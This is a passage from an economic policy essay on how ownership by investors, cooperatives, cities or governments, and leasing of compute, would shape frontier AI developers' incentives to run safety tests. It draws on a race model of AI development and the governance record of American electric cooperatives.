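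That argument is weaker for frontier AI. Taking shareholders out of an insurer removed the main reason to gamble, but AI managers may have their own reasons to launch early. With k at zero, the managers in the example would skip the test whether investors or members owned the developer.

### Which members, and which harms

The members who agreed to the test bore half of the harm, and the delay cost them only their share of the developer's profits. Few real groups of owners would fit that description. The table changes the owners but keeps the test and the possible disaster the same.

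| Owners of the developer | Share of harm (t) | Expected saving | Cost to owners | Want the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.1 | $100 million | $300 million | No |
| Members who lose nothing else from delay | 0.5 | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Users who also miss the new model | 0.5 | $500 million | $550 million | No |
| A city | 0.01 | $10 million | $300 million | No |
| A national government | 0.7 | $700 million | $550 million | Yes |

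Users who own a developer lose more from delay than investors do. If a test delays a new model by three months, both kinds of owner lose the profit on three months of sales, but users also lose whatever the model would have been worth to them above its price. If that extra value is $25 for each of 10 million members, their loss rises from $300 million to $550 million, and they vote against the test. Society as a whole would gain from the test, because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm.

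If a city were the owner, its voters would pay the full cost of a safety test that mainly protected people living elsewhere. Hansmann calls governments "territorial consumer cooperatives", and a national government's territory would include many more of the potential victims. It would still have little reason to count harm to foreigners.

Developers could also be the cooperative's members, as in the proposal for a data centre that small AI companies would own together. They would vote on whether to require one another to test. Each would pay for its own delays, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the cooperative. One member's accident could also bring new laws for all of them. Even if that doubled their share of the harm from 0.1 to 0.2, testing would save them $200 million and cost them $300 million.

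A cooperative of developers might also struggle to enforce its own testing rules. Hansmann observes that hardware shops often own their franchise company jointly, whereas fast-food restaurants rarely do. One dirty restaurant damages the reputation of the whole chain, so the franchise company must be ready to expel it, but firms seem to find it hard to punish their own owners severely. A compute cooperative would face the same difficulty if a careless member held a vote and paid a large part of the rent.

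### When a landlord's conditions hold

A compute owner that only rents out its machines has less control than any of these owners. Hart and colleagues point out that the right to use a building may matter more than owning it, because a company that leases a prison to operate it makes the decisions its contract leaves open. Similarly, a developer that leases a data centre decides which models to run there, within the terms of the lease.

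A landlord, however, can require a test without paying for it. A cooperative whose members bore half the harm would save them $500 million by requiring the test in its lease, and even the city would save its residents $10 million. Landlords might therefore want more testing than the same people would choose if they owned the developer, unless their rent depended on how much customers used the model.

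The tenant will accept the condition only if complying costs less than moving to its next-best supplier. For the investor-owned developer in the example, complying costs $200 million, which is the $300 million cost of the test minus the $100 million its investors save. Suppose the move itself costs $50 million and the other supplier charges $10 million more a month for a year. Moving then costs $170 million in total, so the developer moves and releases the model untested. If data centres were scarce and the other supplier charged $30 million more a month, the total would be $410 million, and the developer would stay and run the test.

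In the cheaper case, the owner could keep the developer as a tenant by lowering its rent by slightly more than $30 million over the year. That would be worthwhile for a cooperative whose members stood to save $500 million, but not for the city, which would save $10 million. Public or cooperative owners of compute could therefore gain some safety by charging developers less rent.

If the lease covered only what runs on the landlord's machines, moving would cost the developer much less, because only the new model would have to run elsewhere. Under a stricter lease that covered everything the developer does, the developer could lose the whole site for releasing an untested model anywhere.

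In May 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rented Anthropic a Memphis data centre called Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then described a condition of this stricter kind, writing that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a term. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and saw this as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

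SpaceX may not need a safety clause, because either side can cancel after an initial period. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports Musk as saying that SpaceX asked for a short lease because it might need the machines back. The two companies later expanded the deal. *Anthropic, Amended*, a commentary by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) on Anthropic's stock-market filings, reports that either side can first give 90 days' notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. Even if a landlord gave notice on the day of a reckless release, the tenant could keep using the machines for about three more months, so cancelling could punish the release but would come too late to prevent it.

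The threat of cancellation could still influence Anthropic, because moving would be expensive. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage grew at an annual rate of eightyfold in early 2026, when it had planned for tenfold, and that the resulting shortage forced it to limit customers' use. By the autumn it was paying $5.0 billion a quarter for short-term compute, which costs more than long-term capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic also has long-term contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but SpaceX could stop supplying it before all of that capacity arrives. Anthropic would find it hardest to refuse a safety condition during that gap, and easier as the new capacity opened.

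A threat to cancel also has to be believable. Anthropic's rent is due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, yet the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) that Musk said in November that SpaceX would gladly take the machines back. SpaceX could use them for its own Grok models or rent them to someone else. These options make its threat credible, but they also give it reasons to cancel that are unrelated to safety. A public landlord with no models of its own would have less reason to misuse a safety clause, but it would lose the rent by enforcing one unless another tenant was waiting.

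## Pressure from investors and pressure from rival developers

When a developer delays a release, its owners wait longer for their profit, and some customers leave for a rival and never return. A cooperative or a government might care less about profit than shareholders do, but the developer would still lose customers because it would have the same competitors.

Suppose the $300 million safety test costs $80 million in testing and delayed profit, and $220 million in profit lost on customers who leave permanently for rivals. Investors who would save $100 million by testing would run the test if they had no rivals, because it would cost them only $80 million. With rivals, it would cost $300 million, so they would refuse. Members who would save $500 million would run it in both cases. But if rivals would take $450 million of profit, the test would cost $530 million, and the members would refuse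 it too.

Rivals also reduce a test's benefit. If half the customers move to a competitor that skips the test, about half the harm the test would have prevented may happen anyway. Members would then save $250 million, less than even the original cost.

Both pressures are hard to observe directly, but they should affect behaviour differently. A developer hurried by investors will probably rush even when it has no close competitor, and become more careful when investors lose power over it. A developer hurried by rivals will probably refuse to wait alone but accept a delay that binds everyone.

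### Who controls the leading developers

Outside investors cannot outvote the people in charge at any of the five leading American developers.

| Developer | Main owners | Who controls the votes | What a public-benefit body can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (26%), Microsoft, staff, other investors | The Foundation, which appoints the directors | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
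| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, staff, Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) | A trust elects four directors; the founders control the vote for the other three | The trust can replace most of the board, but has no clear power over a release |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | No such body |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | No such body |
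| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk | No such body |

Page and Brin, who founded Google, hold a narrow majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026 and sold shares to the public that June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

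Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this duty, so the duty alone gives non-shareholders little protection.

OpenAI took this form in October 2025, under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

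OpenAI's directors are legally barred from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring. If the directors follow that rule, they already disregard any losses that three more months of testing would cause investors.

The rule depends on people who also run the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found that the Foundation and the company had almost identical boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI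 Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that value for the end of 2025, a year in which the Foundation made about $41 million in grants. A non-profit owner can therefore want a high share price as much as any investor does, even if its only reason is to give more away later.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. Shareholders elect the rest, but one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of that vote. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of the stock but have no general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). These two companies, which are among Anthropic's largest suppliers of rented compute, therefore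 cannot elect directors.

It is doubtful whether the trust could stop a particular release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can block company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) cites a passage in the filing that gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They mainly choose directors and give advice. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

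Founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The trustees elect their own successors, and one of them left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), so the trustees are close to the company they oversee. But outside shareholders will stay weak even after the founders leave. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors would need years to replace them all.

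### What investors can do without votes

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, fired Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Investors had therefore helped reverse a decision they had no formal right to make. They didn't overrule a safety decision, since an independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a worry about AI safety. Even if OpenAI had been a cooperative, its staff could have helped reverse the decision by threatening to quit.

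Investors also have power because developers need their capital. OpenAI's earlier rules capped an investor's profit at 100 times the original stake, and anything above that would have gone to its non-profit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, as Transformer explains. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, without fixing a date. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) thought the company was losing its lead to Google and Anthropic and had few other sources for the money it needed. So pressure from rivals can make investors more powerful. A cooperative developer in the same position would have to borrow instead, and its lenders could set conditions of their own.

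Anthropic has less need for new investors for now. Mowshowitz reads it as having had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner puts its proceeds from selling shares at about $117 billion. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 total $70.7 billion, or nearly $18 billion a quarter. Anthropic could pay that during a three-month delay without raising more money.

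Anthropic's long-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it can meet them only if sales keep growing. Commitments this large give a developer a reason to release new models quickly whoever owns it, because new owners, even if they were Anthropic's own customers, would inherit the contracts.

### Promises dropped and products held back

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued in the new version that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

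This argument is about rivals, but a company that only wanted to please investors could also have made it. The timing is some evidence against investor pressure as the explanation. Anthropic had no public shareholders yet, and according to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors that same month. The trust was financially disinterested, but its right to elect most of the board did not preserve the commitment.

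Anthropic took a similar position when it filed to sell shares in October. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. That tone suits prospective investors, so it is some evidence that investor pressure affects at least what Anthropic writes.

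In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later. Securities law may have encouraged the disclosure, because a company that hides important facts from buyers of its shares can face lawsuits. Investors' interests can favour openness about a risk even when they don't favour reducing it.

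On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitments, The Next Web reported. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. A new owner who still wanted Anthropic to win the race would be open to the same criticism.

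Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees at both companies commonly own shares, which would probably lose value if releases stopped, so they have a financial reason to keep such fears to themselves. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

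Both statements are hypothetical, but Anthropic has already given up or risked business for the sake of restraint at least twice. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, when its lead in hacking ability meant it had less to lose by waiting than it would have had in a close race. Earlier that year it refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. According to AllMind, a federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

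In the dispute with the department, the pressure to drop a safeguard came from the government as a customer. Pressure from investors and rivals explains little of the dispute. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have changed the policy without a lawsuit, which seriously weakens the case that public ownership is safer.

These cases are more consistent with pressure from rivals than with pressure from shareholders' votes. They are weaker evidence on whether money matters, because founders such as Page, Zuckerberg and Musk own a lot of stock themselves and could be in a hurry for the same reasons as any other investor.

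### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety developers would give up if rivalry were their only reason to do so. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

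The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

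> se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is known, the most capable team always wins. It needs only to be fast enough to discourage the runner-up, so its safety equals the gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

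| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity between teams and usually with the number of teams. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Raising μ, the importance of capability, always lowers the risk, since cutting corners helps less when skill decides the race. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows it is weak or closely chased has more reason to take risks.

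The percentages are not forecasts, because real developers release models every few months, share the market and can cause a disaster without being in the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster destroys everything the winner hoped to gain, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. Investors who bear only a tenth of the harm would still accept some risk. The model therefore covers only the pressure from rivals and leaves out the conflict between owners and bystanders.

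### One public developer or one merged project

Suppose a government buys one of five private developers and runs it purely for the public good, with an enmity of 0. The other four keep an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their method can be extended to this case. With μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the public developer chooses a safety level of 0.40, and the private ones raise theirs from 0.20 to 0.23. The public developer wins 8 per cent of the time, and the probability of disaster falls from 80 to 76 per cent.

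Even this ideal owner gives up more than half of the available safety. It does not care about winning for its own sake, but taking every precaution would almost certainly mean losing to a more careless rival. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier in much the same way, so a public developer with excellent motives might behave rather like Anthropic.

A public developer does far more good when it has only one private rival. It can then choose complete safety, and the private developer raises its own safety level from 0.50 to 0.82 because it is likely to beat a slow opponent without gambling on safety. The risk falls from 50 to 12 per cent.

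A public option would normally add a new developer rather than buy an existing one. In the same model, four private teams have a 75 per cent probability of disaster, and adding a fifth, public-spirited team raises it to 76 per cent. The risk rises because the careful newcomer gives the others another competitor without replacing a careless team. If the newcomer also had less compute or less experienced staff than the others, it would win even less often.

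Governments may not have low enmity. A government that owned a developer might fear a foreign rival's success more than shareholders would, and push the developer to go faster. Members of a cooperative could worry less about losing, since they could buy the winner's service, unless they had invested a lot of their own money in the cooperative.

Shareholders can own stakes in several competitors. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it profits somewhat if Anthropic beats Google DeepMind. The commission in Senator Sanders's bill would go much further and own half of every large developer. If that cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 among five teams, the risk in the no-information case would fall from 80 to 60 per cent, a much larger reduction than from owning one developer outright. This would work only if the commission's directors could persuade the developers' managers to care about the fund's whole portfolio,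 which antitrust law might prevent.

Merging developers reduces the risk only slightly until few are left. At full enmity, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80 to 75 per cent, and going down to two lowers it to 50 per cent. A single project has no rivals to beat, so it takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number.

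A single project would remove the pressure from rivals, but its safety would depend entirely on its owners and managers. Investors who owned it could still reject a test that would benefit society more than it cost. If a government owned it, officials could loosen its safeguards, and there would be no other supplier to turn to. A project that left out China would still have a rival. Regulators would also have no comparable developer to compare its costs or testing with.

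### Whether a public competitor would change the others

A regulator often can't tell whether a company's costs are necessary, because the company knows its own business better. Yardstick competition is a way round this. In Andrei Shleifer's version, from *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the regulator lets each local monopoly charge a price equal to the average cost of similar companies elsewhere. A company then gains nothing by exaggerating its own costs, because they don't affect its price. If the others average $12 and it gets its cost down to $10, it keeps the $2 difference.

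A public producer can also serve as a yardstick for private ones. Franklin Roosevelt promoted federal power projects partly by arguing that they would show what electricity should cost. A public AI developer could publish how long its safety tests took, what they cost and which dangers they found. Private developers would find it harder to argue that they could not spend three more months on testing if a public laboratory had just spent three months on similar tests.

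Somebody would still have to act on the comparison. Customers who can't judge a model's danger may not reward the careful developer, and a regulator would need legal power to make other developers equally careful. Publication could also backfire, because knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases risk in the race model. A public developer should therefore share its testing methods more freely than news of how close it is to a breakthrough.

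Economists have also studied mixed oligopoly, in which a few public and private firms compete in one market. Suppose two firms face demand of 100 minus the price, and a firm that makes q units has costs of q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If both maximise profit, each makes 25 units and the price is 50. If one becomes public and expands until the price equals the cost of its last unit, it makes 40 units. The private firm then cuts back to 20, the price falls to 40, and the private firm loses over a third of its profit.

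This kind of public firm isn't always worth having. De Fraja and Delbono, in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (1989), showed that with enough private competitors, society can do better if the public firm maximises profit. In the example, four are enough. The public firm's expansion still lowers the price from about 29 to 25, but the firm makes so much of the output, at rising cost, that the total benefit to society is slightly smaller than if it maximised profit.

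A public AI service could similarly lower prices without making private models safer. A private developer with thinner profits loses less by delaying a release, but it also has less money for testing and less to lose from a disaster.

Some historical evidence suggests that public ownership, or the threat of it, affects private firms. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) compared public and private prices in more than 15,000 American markets, covering nearly all the electricity generated for homes. Earlier research on large cities had found that public power was cheaper. In the fuller data, the price difference at typical levels of monthly use was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940.

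This could mean that ownership made little difference, but Kitchens and Jaworski suggest that private companies kept their prices down because dissatisfied residents could get their town to take over the supply. Public utilities had to worry about elections and the growth of private provision. If they are right, comparing the two groups' prices understates the effect of public ownership, because the threat of it also lowered prices in towns that never adopted it.

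Their findings are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Prices could also have converged because of state regulation, new technology or the federal reforms of the 1930s. To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers could compare similar private companies in towns that could easily have taken them over and in towns that could not. Modern comparisons of utilities' costs have other problems.

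The threat would also be harder to use against an AI developer. A private utility in 1935 had a local monopoly and poles and wires it couldn't move, so a town could take over the whole local business and keep all the customers. A developer that lost a data centre to a city could keep serving the city's residents from elsewhere. Only a national government could threaten the developer itself, and even that government would have no such power over the developer's foreign competitors.

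Competition already gives developers a reason to keep prices down, as the threat of takeover may have done for power companies. Developers need more pressure on safety, but competition in a worldwide market discourages them from responding to it. A power company that cut its rates to satisfy the town council lost some profit but kept its customers, while a developer that added three months of testing to satisfy a government could lose profit and also lose customers to rivals.

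## Whether members control their electric cooperatives

If a cooperative owned a frontier developer, its members would still depend on managers to carry out their wishes. Electric cooperatives offer nearly a century of evidence on whether members can make managers do so. Members formally elect a board, which hires and supervises the manager, but many boards have found ways to select their own directors.

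Part of the reason is that each member has little money at stake. The safety test in the earlier example would leave ten million members better off by an average of only $20 each. Most people value an evening of their time at more than that, so they have little reason to spend one studying the candidates for the board, and one vote in ten million will almost certainly not change the result. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) argues that electric cooperatives have had this problem since the 1930s. A shareholder with a tenth of a company's stock has good reason to watch the managers, and enough votes to worry them. Nobody can build up such a stake in a cooperative with one vote per member, however much electricity they buy.

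### Turnout

In the early years, 20 to 30 per cent of members typically came to the annual meeting, where they elected the board. The federal officials who had helped set up the cooperatives already complained of apathy. Later turnout was mostly much lower. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for local ownership, analysed federal data for 2006 to 2011 in *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) and found that more than 70 per cent of cooperatives had turnouts below 10 per cent. Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii had one of the highest, at 31 per cent, while Roanoke in North Carolina averaged 4 per cent.

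Small, remote cooperatives usually got 20 to 30 per cent, but those around cities often got less than 5 per cent. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to organise AI users in the same way. A cooperative with ten million members would be more than 25 times the size of Pedernales in Texas, the largest electric cooperative, and its members would not share a town or county.

More recently, Berner and Liang (2025), in *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative*, surveyed 436 cooperatives of all kinds for the University of Wisconsin. Consumer cooperatives, most of them food shops and credit unions, had average turnouts of roughly 8 to 11 per cent at their latest board elections and annual meetings. Only 28 of the 436 were utilities, and only 12 per cent of the cooperatives that received the survey took part, so the results are at best a rough guide to electric cooperatives.

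Among other kinds of cooperative, turnout was above 80 per cent in worker cooperatives, which had a median of seven members. It was around 50 per cent in cooperatives formed to buy supplies or share services, though only 17 of these took part. People probably vote more when there are few of them and their livelihood depends on the result. A compute cooperative of AI developers might therefore have attentive members even if a cooperative of AI users did not.

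Turnout is higher in city elections than in most electric cooperatives' elections. *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith, 2026) reports that city turnout is often at least 20 per cent even in off years, although city voters are also choosing who will run the police and repair the roads. Small shareholders in large companies, like most cooperative members, usually don't vote. But investment and pension funds own much of the stock and vote nearly all their shares, so the directors of an ordinary listed company face a few voters who pay close attention. The funds' votes matter less at a developer like Meta, where they cannot outvote the founder.

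### From member to manager

The fullest account of how members lose control is Sandeep Vaheesan's *Grassroots Democracies?*, written for *Tackling Corporate Power*, a 2023 American Economic Association conference session. Vaheesan is at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies. Vaheesan's history of American electrification, *Democracy in Power* (2024), has a chapter with the same title. The book argues for more public power, so Vaheesan has no obvious motive to make cooperatives look bad. But the worst cases came to light through lawsuits and newspaper investigations. They show what can go wrong, but nobody knows how many of the roughly 900 electric cooperatives are like them.

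To control their cooperative, members first have to know that they own it. In a poll of Texas cooperative members in the late 1940s, two thirds did not realise this. Jeter and colleagues suggest that this was partly because government loans had paid for the power lines, so members had invested almost nothing of their own. Many members still don't know that they are more than customers, according to The Nation's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op*. An AI cooperative that enrolled people through a box on a subscription form would probably have the same problem.

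Members also need a choice of candidates. In the Wisconsin survey, two thirds of the cooperatives that elect a board have a nominating committee, which the board usually appoints. Candidates whom the committee rejects can often get on the ballot by petition, which takes 15 signatures at St. Croix Electric Cooperative and 250 at Shenandoah Valley. In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, collected more than 500 signatures to run for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky. No sitting director there had faced an opponent in the cooperative's 71 years. Some boards put up other obstacles. Organisers told Smith that Blue Ridge Electric Cooperative in South Carolina kept a woman off the ballot in 2025 for supposedly paying one bill a day late, and that they could not find the rule in the bylaws.

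From 1976 to 2007, the Pedernales board picked the committee that decided who could run for election. In 2017, the directors of Tri-County Electric Cooperative in South Carolina, which has about 18,000 meters, put six of their relatives on its nine-member committee. Uncontested elections are common even without such tactics. In the Wisconsin survey, 55 per cent of the elected boards had not had a contested election in three years.

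A challenger who gets onto the ballot may still lose to proxy votes, which members authorise someone else to cast for them. Before each annual meeting, Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia mails its members a proxy form, and those who return it enter a raffle for an iPad or a similar prize. If they return the form blank, the board gets their vote. In the 2021 election, 3,613 members voted for Roddy Mitchell, more than twice as many as for the runner-up. The board then cast its 6,049 proxies for Eric Paulson, who had come third, and Paulson won. Those proxies came from less than 4 per cent of the membership. Vaheesan found that the board had also used proxies to swing elections in 2016, 2017 and 2019.

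Federal officials had tried to prevent this. The model law they drafted in the 1930s banned proxy voting unless a cooperative's bylaws allowed it, and then let each person cast no more than three proxies. But it left most other election rules to the bylaws, and some states adopted only parts of it.

Jeter and colleagues see a drawback in banning proxies, because members who cannot attend the meeting then have no vote. Smith answers that a postal ballot solves this problem without handing votes to the board. Proxies can hand votes to the board at Citizens Electric in Missouri, where a committee that the board appoints can vote on behalf of any member who once gave a proxy and hasn't returned a ballot since. This probably explains why the cooperative's turnout was regularly above 90 per cent in the federal data, and it means that the committee may be choosing the directors.

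Boards can also benefit when too few members turn up. Most cooperatives set a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid election. Black Warrior Electric in Alabama, which has 26,000 members, needed 5 per cent of them. At its annual meeting in April 2016, which the board held on a weekday morning, a lawyer announced that the required 1,276 members were not there, and the board reappointed itself. Members had elected none of the directors then serving, and the general manager admitted under oath that no annual meeting had reached a quorum since 1950.

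Lowering the quorum would not necessarily have helped, because a few employees and friends of the board can decide the result when the quorum is low. Middle Georgia EMC, which serves seven counties, holds its election midweek at one church and allows an hour and a half for it. In 2025 all three directors won without opposition.

Finally, the board has to supervise the manager. Bennie Fuelberg ran Pedernales for more than 30 years and earned $1.4 million in 2007. The board's president, who received $1 million between 2001 and 2007, admitted knowing very little about the business. The cooperative paid a law firm that passed money on to relatives of directors and managers, including Fuelberg's brother. It also kept hundreds of millions of dollars in surplus that belonged to its members. At Tri-County, each director collected at least $45,000 in 2016 for a part-time job that paid $10,000 at the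 state-owned power company. One director claimed to have worked on 30 February.

Honest directors can also find it hard to challenge managers on technical questions. The boards of generation and transmission cooperatives consist of representatives from the local cooperatives, and Vaheesan finds that they often approve what managers propose because the plants and finances are complicated. When Great River Energy in Minnesota asked its 28 members to approve the sale of a coal plant, only Connexus, the largest, refused. Customers elected to a developer's board would probably find its safety tests at least as hard to judge as a power plant, so they might also defer to managers.

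An outsider can also protect shareholders in a badly run company by buying it and replacing its managers. Jeter and colleagues report that investor-owned utilities had bought only twelve electric cooperatives by the 1980s, the last of them in 1972. Cooperatives then set up a defence fund and, over the following decade, used it to win 105 disputes over attempted takeovers and territory.

Jeter and colleagues suggest making takeovers easier to put pressure on managers, but a successful bidder would probably turn the cooperative into an investor-owned company (demutualisation). Members of an AI cooperative might get better managers that way, but they would lose all their votes, including those on safety. As an alternative, Jeter and colleagues propose a stronger federal regulator for cooperatives that take on a new public task, such as rural broadband. That would keep member ownership but rely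 on the government to watch the managers.

### Whether low turnout shows satisfaction

People who like their electricity service have little reason to vote, so low turnout could mean that members are satisfied. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, told ILSR that directors would find this "convenient to believe", but that low turnout might also mean that members were frustrated or felt unable to judge the candidates. Turnout at Kauai rises when prices are high or an issue is contentious. An early observer of the cooperatives likewise noticed that members acted when something was seriously wrong, but seldom otherwise. If so, the vote could still protect members, because managers would know that there was a limit to what members would tolerate.

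Tri-County is the best example. In 2018 a newspaper, *The State*, reported what the directors had been paying themselves. Around 1,600 members petitioned for a special meeting, where members voted overwhelmingly to dismiss the board. All the directors resigned on 21 August, and members elected new ones in November. The state legislature then banned proxy voting at electric cooperatives, allowed early voting and made boards disclose their pay. The number of petitioners was equal to only about 9 per cent of the number of meters the cooperative served, so a revolt can succeed without most members taking part.

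Pedernales was harder to change, and its members needed the state's help to regain control. They rebelled in 2007 after lawsuits and newspaper reports, but every director up for re-election that summer won. Fuelberg and the board's president agreed to leave only when prosecutors opened an investigation and state legislators threatened to step in. Courts later convicted Fuelberg and the cooperative's general counsel of fraud, although appeals reduced Fuelberg's sentence and overturned part of the lawyer's conviction. New managers opened board meetings to the public, reduced the board's power over nominations and proxies, and lowered rates.

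Members of both cooperatives had put up with these boards for years because they didn't know what was going on, so their silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied. A better test is whether more people vote when voting becomes easier.

Members of Black Warrior sued the board in 2016, and the next year the board proposed new bylaws that let it count postal ballots towards the quorum. Critics opposed the package, which also gave the board new powers, but the members approved it. In November 2017 the cooperative held its first board election for more than 60 years, and members elected three new trustees. About 3,000 members voted by post and 100 in person, together 12 per cent of the membership. Without the postal ballots, the meeting would have lacked a quorum and the board would have reappointed itself again.

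NineStar in Indiana introduced early and online voting after a change in state law. In 2021, 1,700 members voted, about a tenth of the membership and three times the previous record. Four new directors joined the board. Online voting may not be the only reason turnout rose, because NineStar sends every member a sheet in which the candidates make their own case, and most of its seats are contested. Roanoke's turnout also reached about 10 per cent after it moved voting online, but nobody ran against the incumbents.

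These results suggest that inconvenience explains much of the low turnout, though even in the improved cooperatives only about one member in ten voted. Scholars disagree about how much to expect from member control. Smith wants members to use tax rules and lawsuits to force boards to reform. Klass and Chan (2022) are more hopeful and treat member control as a foundation for cleaner energy and wider democratic accountability. *Lessons from Electric Cooperatives* (Lenhart 2023) describes cooperatives that are looking for new ways to involve their members.

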